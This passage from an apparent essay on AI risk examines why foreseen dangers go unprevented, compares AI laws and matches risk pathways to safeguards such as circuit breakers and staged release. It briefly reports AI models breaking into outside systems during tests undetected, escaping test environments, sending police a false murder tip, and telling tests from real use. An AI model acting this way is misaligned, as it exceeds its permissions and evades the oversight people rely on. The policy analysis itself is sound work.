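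Past recoveries are strong evidence that people can cope with a failure when most of what they rely on still works. They are weaker evidence that people could cope with many failures at once, and weakest on extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

Companies can test part of their ability to recover. Business Quarter recommends that they check whether critical work can continue when AI systems behave unexpectedly. A bank could switch off its AI for a day and see whether staff can still process payments. But during the test, its suppliers, its phone network and every other bank would be working normally.

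## Whether foreseen dangers get prevented

The reassurance argument assumes that people will usually prevent a danger they foresee. People have prevented some disasters this way, but they have let others happen after seeing them coming for years. Suppose a bank switches off its AI for a day and finds that its staff can no longer process payments. The bank has discovered the danger before anyone is harmed, but fixing it means paying for training and extra staff that it may not need for years.

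### Predictable surprises

In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, then both at Harvard Business School, define a predictable surprise as an event that catches people unprepared even though they had all the information they needed to expect it. One of their main examples is the attacks of September 11, 2001. American officials had known for years that airport security was weak, and airlines had resisted expensive improvements.

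Foreseen dangers can go unprevented partly because prevention costs money now and brings benefits later, if at all. When it works, nobody can point to the disaster that didn't happen, so a politician who pays for it gets little credit. The costs and benefits also fall on different people. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of ten companies £10 million and save each of 50 million people an average of £4. The rule would save £200 million in total and cost £100 million, but each company would have a strong reason to lobby against it, and hardly anyone would lobby for it to save £4.

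AI companies also have a financial interest in the rules that govern them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The journalist Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Many safety advocates also objected. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Public criticism can evidently limit a company's influence, at least when a draft leaks.

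Bazerman and Watkins chose their cases after the disasters had happened, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An official may get 100 credible warnings a year, only one of which comes true. If acting on each warning costs £10 million and the disaster would cost £500 million, acting on all of them costs twice as much as the disaster. Ignoring a warning can therefore be reasonable, even if it looks foolish later. But if the warnings are of a catastrophe that would cost £100 billion, acting on all 100 is worthwhile, because it costs only 1% as much as the catastrophe.

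### How a risk comes to seem normal

People can also see a danger clearly and then slowly stop treating it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. Their designers assumed the gas would never damage them, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers investigated, decided the seals still had a margin of safety, and approved further flights. When they later found more damage, they compared it with damage that earlier flights had survived. According to Vaughan, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules but changed how much damage they considered acceptable.

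The Challenger disaster happened on the space shuttle's 25th flight. Even if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 38%. By the rule of three, 24 successes show only that the risk per flight is probably below about 12%, which is far too high for a vehicle carrying people.

With AI, even the record of successes may be wrong. Anthropic discovered one of its models' break-ins only months after it happened, and until then the test seemed to have passed without trouble. A company that gives its agents a little more access after each month without a known incident could be relying on months in which incidents went unnoticed.

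### The year 2000 and the ozone layer

In the 1990s, many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing these programs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. But some faults remained. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

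The spending was probably both necessary and partly wasteful. Countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, which led some people to conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. But those countries used a lot of software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, and some depended less on computers.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with a slower danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Thirteen years after that warning, governments agreed in the treaty to cut CFC production, and every UN member eventually joined. A UN assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

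Even for the ozone layer, a forecast was not enough to get people to act. Scientists had predicted gradual thinning, and the discovery of a large hole over Antarctica in 1985 surprised them and made the problem seem much more urgent. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and later paid poorer countries to switch to alternatives.

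In both cases, people knew what caused the problem, who had to fix it and how to tell when they had finished. Known software flaws meet most of those conditions, which may be why Microsoft could repair so many in a month. The gradual loss of human influence meets almost none of them. No single company is responsible, no substitute is ready, and each employer may save money by replacing its staff. Everyone also had the same deadline for the year 2000 problem, whereas forecasts of individual AI abilities have been wrong by months or years.

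### The best case for optimism

A stronger argument for optimism is that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing an AI method, building a product with it, and getting people to use that product well. The last step takes decades because organisations have to change how they work. For example, factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because they first had to reorganise their buildings and staff around it.

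Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence concerns decisions about people, such as who is likely to commit a crime or make an insurance claim. They listed about 50 such uses of AI and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. When hospitals did adopt a more complex tool, Epic's system for predicting sepsis, it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the tool's inputs during development was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help predict sepsis that the doctor hasn't noticed yet. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators more careful.

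They also think most protection should come at the point where someone tries to use a model's output to do harm. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so refusing such requests would block a lot of honest work. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Similarly, companies that sell dangerous biological materials can check their customers, whatever they have learned from a chatbot.

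This is a much better argument than the claim that people will notice dangerous abilities in time, because it addresses how known capabilities cause harm. But it depends on adoption staying slow. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Since then, AI has come to write most of Google's production code. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is moving faster than safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that very rapid adoption could leave regulators too late to intervene, and they recommend monitoring its speed. Their analysis excludes military AI.

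They expect organisations to give an AI system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) describes how Waymo did roughly this with its driverless taxis, starting with safety drivers and keeping the taxis within a part of suburban Phoenix with new roads and good weather. But Skorburg thinks AI agents are developing in the opposite way, because companies release them with abilities far ahead of their reliability. Some models have also gained access to real systems by accident, without first proving reliable.

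By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were putting more weight on preparation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect abilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to be widely available. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace, but they call resilience, the ability to absorb harm and keep working, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want resilience to become central and alignment (making models behave as intended) to be only one part of a broad set of defences.

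Resilience may now be getting more money, as the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience (Woollaston, 2026, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*). How much protection this provides will depend on how the foundation spends it. Kapoor and colleagues are hopeful about what institutions could do if people reform them, which is more cautious than expecting foreseen dangers to be prevented automatically.

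### What a test of ability misses

Most current safeguards depend on what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has or may have it.

Suppose such a framework requires extra safeguards when a model scores at least 70 on a test of dangerous ability, and a new model scores 60. People use it ten million times a day, it makes one serious mistake in a million uses, and reviewers catch 90% of those mistakes, so about one a day gets through. A year later, people use the same model a billion times a day, and half of them have stopped reviewing its work. About 550 serious mistakes a day then get through. The framework requires nothing new, because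 the model still scores 60. The score also wouldn't change if every hospital in a country bought the model.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes abilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". How much harm a system does also depends on who uses it, what it connects to and how well its targets can defend themselves. The paper therefore recommends replacing tests of ability alone with models that lay out the steps leading to a harm and give each step a probability.

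One method estimates how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage results. Another uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each factor has a table of probabilities for every combination of the factors that influence it. A factor with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table of 1,024 entries, and one with 20 needs more than a million. A standard network also can't represent loops, such as when a power cut disables the phones that repair crews need to restore power.

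There is little data to put into these models. Jackson and colleagues note that public lists of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped find each flaw, and that companies report their successes more readily than their failures. As more attackers use AI, attacks made without it will also become harder to find for comparison. The paper concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and some kinds of loss of control, and leaves out job losses.

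Tests of a model's abilities still have advantages. A developer can run them before release, and one company is clearly responsible for acting on the results. By contrast, the number of hospitals using a model depends on the decisions of many buyers, and the developer may not know about those decisions. Testing abilities makes sense for biological weapons, where one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because of such tests, before anyone had come to harm.

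### What the laws count

Laws on advanced AI differ in how much they consider a model's use as well as its abilities.

| Law or draft | Harm it is meant to prevent | Models it covers | Whether use matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Very little |
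| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | Very little |
| The EU's AI Act | Large effects on the EU market, health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely | Presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, plus others the European Commission designates | Yes, including the number of users |
| SAFE AI Act, a US draft from December 2026 | Breaches of government safety standards, and serious and immediate dangers | Frontier models, the most advanced ones | Partly, through human oversight and liability |

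The words "single incident" in California's definition exclude much of the harm that heavy use could cause. If a fault in a chatbot contributed to one death in each of 1,000 separate conversations, the total would be 20 times the law's threshold, but no single incident would meet it. The law also covers only certain types of incident: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's or user's control. An AI-written update that crashed millions of computers would probably not count, even if it cost as much as the CrowdStrike failure.

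New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people, then brought the law closer to California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a federal draft also largely follows the state definitions. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out its law will matter across the United States and beyond, so a gap in its definition could spread.

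The EU's AI Act comes closest to taking account of how widely a model is used. When the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it can consider the number of registered users and the tools the model can access. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. But it defines systemic risk as specific to models with "high-impact capabilities", so an old, weak model that every hospital relied on might still be hard to classify as a systemic risk. The duties that come with that classification also fall on the model's developer, who can't make a hospital keep a backup.

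*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three serious federal bills in the United States. The Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, even internal use. Regulators could require "meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which would make releasing an unreliable agent more expensive. Customers would still decide how much access to give an agent, so developers might have to limit that access in their contracts.

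Most of these measures would start only after 18 months. In that time, the cost of a given level of AI performance would fall about 47-fold at the rate Epoch AI estimates. The government could order emergency halts almost immediately after the bill became law, but so far the bill has one Republican backer.

The bill does show that people can react quickly to a visible danger. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs justified it partly by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, statement from her office, 2026).

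### Matching measures to pathways

For each known-capability pathway, somebody could watch for a sign of growing danger and respond with a measure that acts on it directly.

| Pathway | What to watch | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rare faults | Number of uses and reported failures | Staged release and incident reporting |
| Cheap cyberattacks | Unrepaired flaws and the price of attacks | Early access for defenders, and money for repairs |
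| Biological attack | Novices' success in laboratories, and suspicious orders | Safeguards on models and checks on buyers |
| Correlated failure | Share of essential services using one model or supplier | Supplier diversity and staged updates |
| Delegated decisions | Permissions, and how often people review actions | Limits on access, and circuit breakers |
| Gradual disempowerment | Share of income and decisions that goes to AI | Wider ownership and stronger democratic institutions |
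| AI-enabled coup | Who controls military and internal models | Outside inspection and protection for whistleblowers |

Staged release, which gives a new model to a few people first, finds common faults quickly but rare ones slowly. Suppose a chatbot normally answers 2.5 billion messages a day and its developer gives an update to 1% of users, who report one failure in 100. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 messages would produce 25 reports a day, while one that occurs once in 2.5 million would produce one report every ten days. The main drawback of staged release is delay. Waymo spent more than a decade developing its cars before it opened a driverless service to the public, and during that time people continued to die in ordinary cars. Project Glasswing used a different kind of staging, in which defenders got the model first.

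The break-ins during Anthropic's tests are a good reason to limit access. But an agent without access to email can't answer a customer, and a test without the internet is less realistic. The lack of realism could become a bigger problem as models get better at telling tests from real use.

When organisations use AI from different suppliers, one failure can reach fewer of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare reliance on one AI model to reliance on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread easily because so many computers ran it. But adding a second supplier costs money, and its model may be worse than the first supplier's and often makes the same mistakes. Encouraging more developers, particularly those who let anyone download their models, also gives attackers more models to choose from. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such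 openness could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever existed.

A circuit breaker stops a process automatically when something unusual happens. The five-second pause during the Flash Crash is the best evidence that circuit breakers can work, but a badly designed one can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the day if prices fell by 7%. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, apparently because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. Regulators then suspended the rule.

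An AI agent could have a similar breaker that froze its payments if they reached five times the usual amount in an hour. The breaker would respond to what the agent was doing, regardless of its test scores. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems "deemed capable" of catastrophic harm. That trigger could work sooner, but it depends on officials judging ability correctly, and it could miss a system with ordinary abilities that is used for a dangerous job.

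Incident reporting can reveal problems that no single company would recognise. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Flying has become much safer since then, although better aircraft and training also contributed. The drawbacks are that some mistakes go unpunished and someone has to read all the reports. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would not have qualified.

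Researchers found and fixed a weakness in the screening of synthetic DNA orders before anyone is known to have exploited it, which is rare. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. Before publishing, they worked with the software's suppliers on a fix, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening costs money and delays legitimate orders, and it protects much less if some DNA suppliers don't do it.

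The two pathways to a loss of human control are the hardest to match with preventive measures. Giving citizens shares in AI companies could preserve some of their influence, but owners would have to give up part of their wealth, and no country has tried this on the scale that the end of most paid work would require. Government evaluators inside AI companies might discover a model that secretly serves the executive who trained it, but they would be much less useful against a head of state who could dismiss them.
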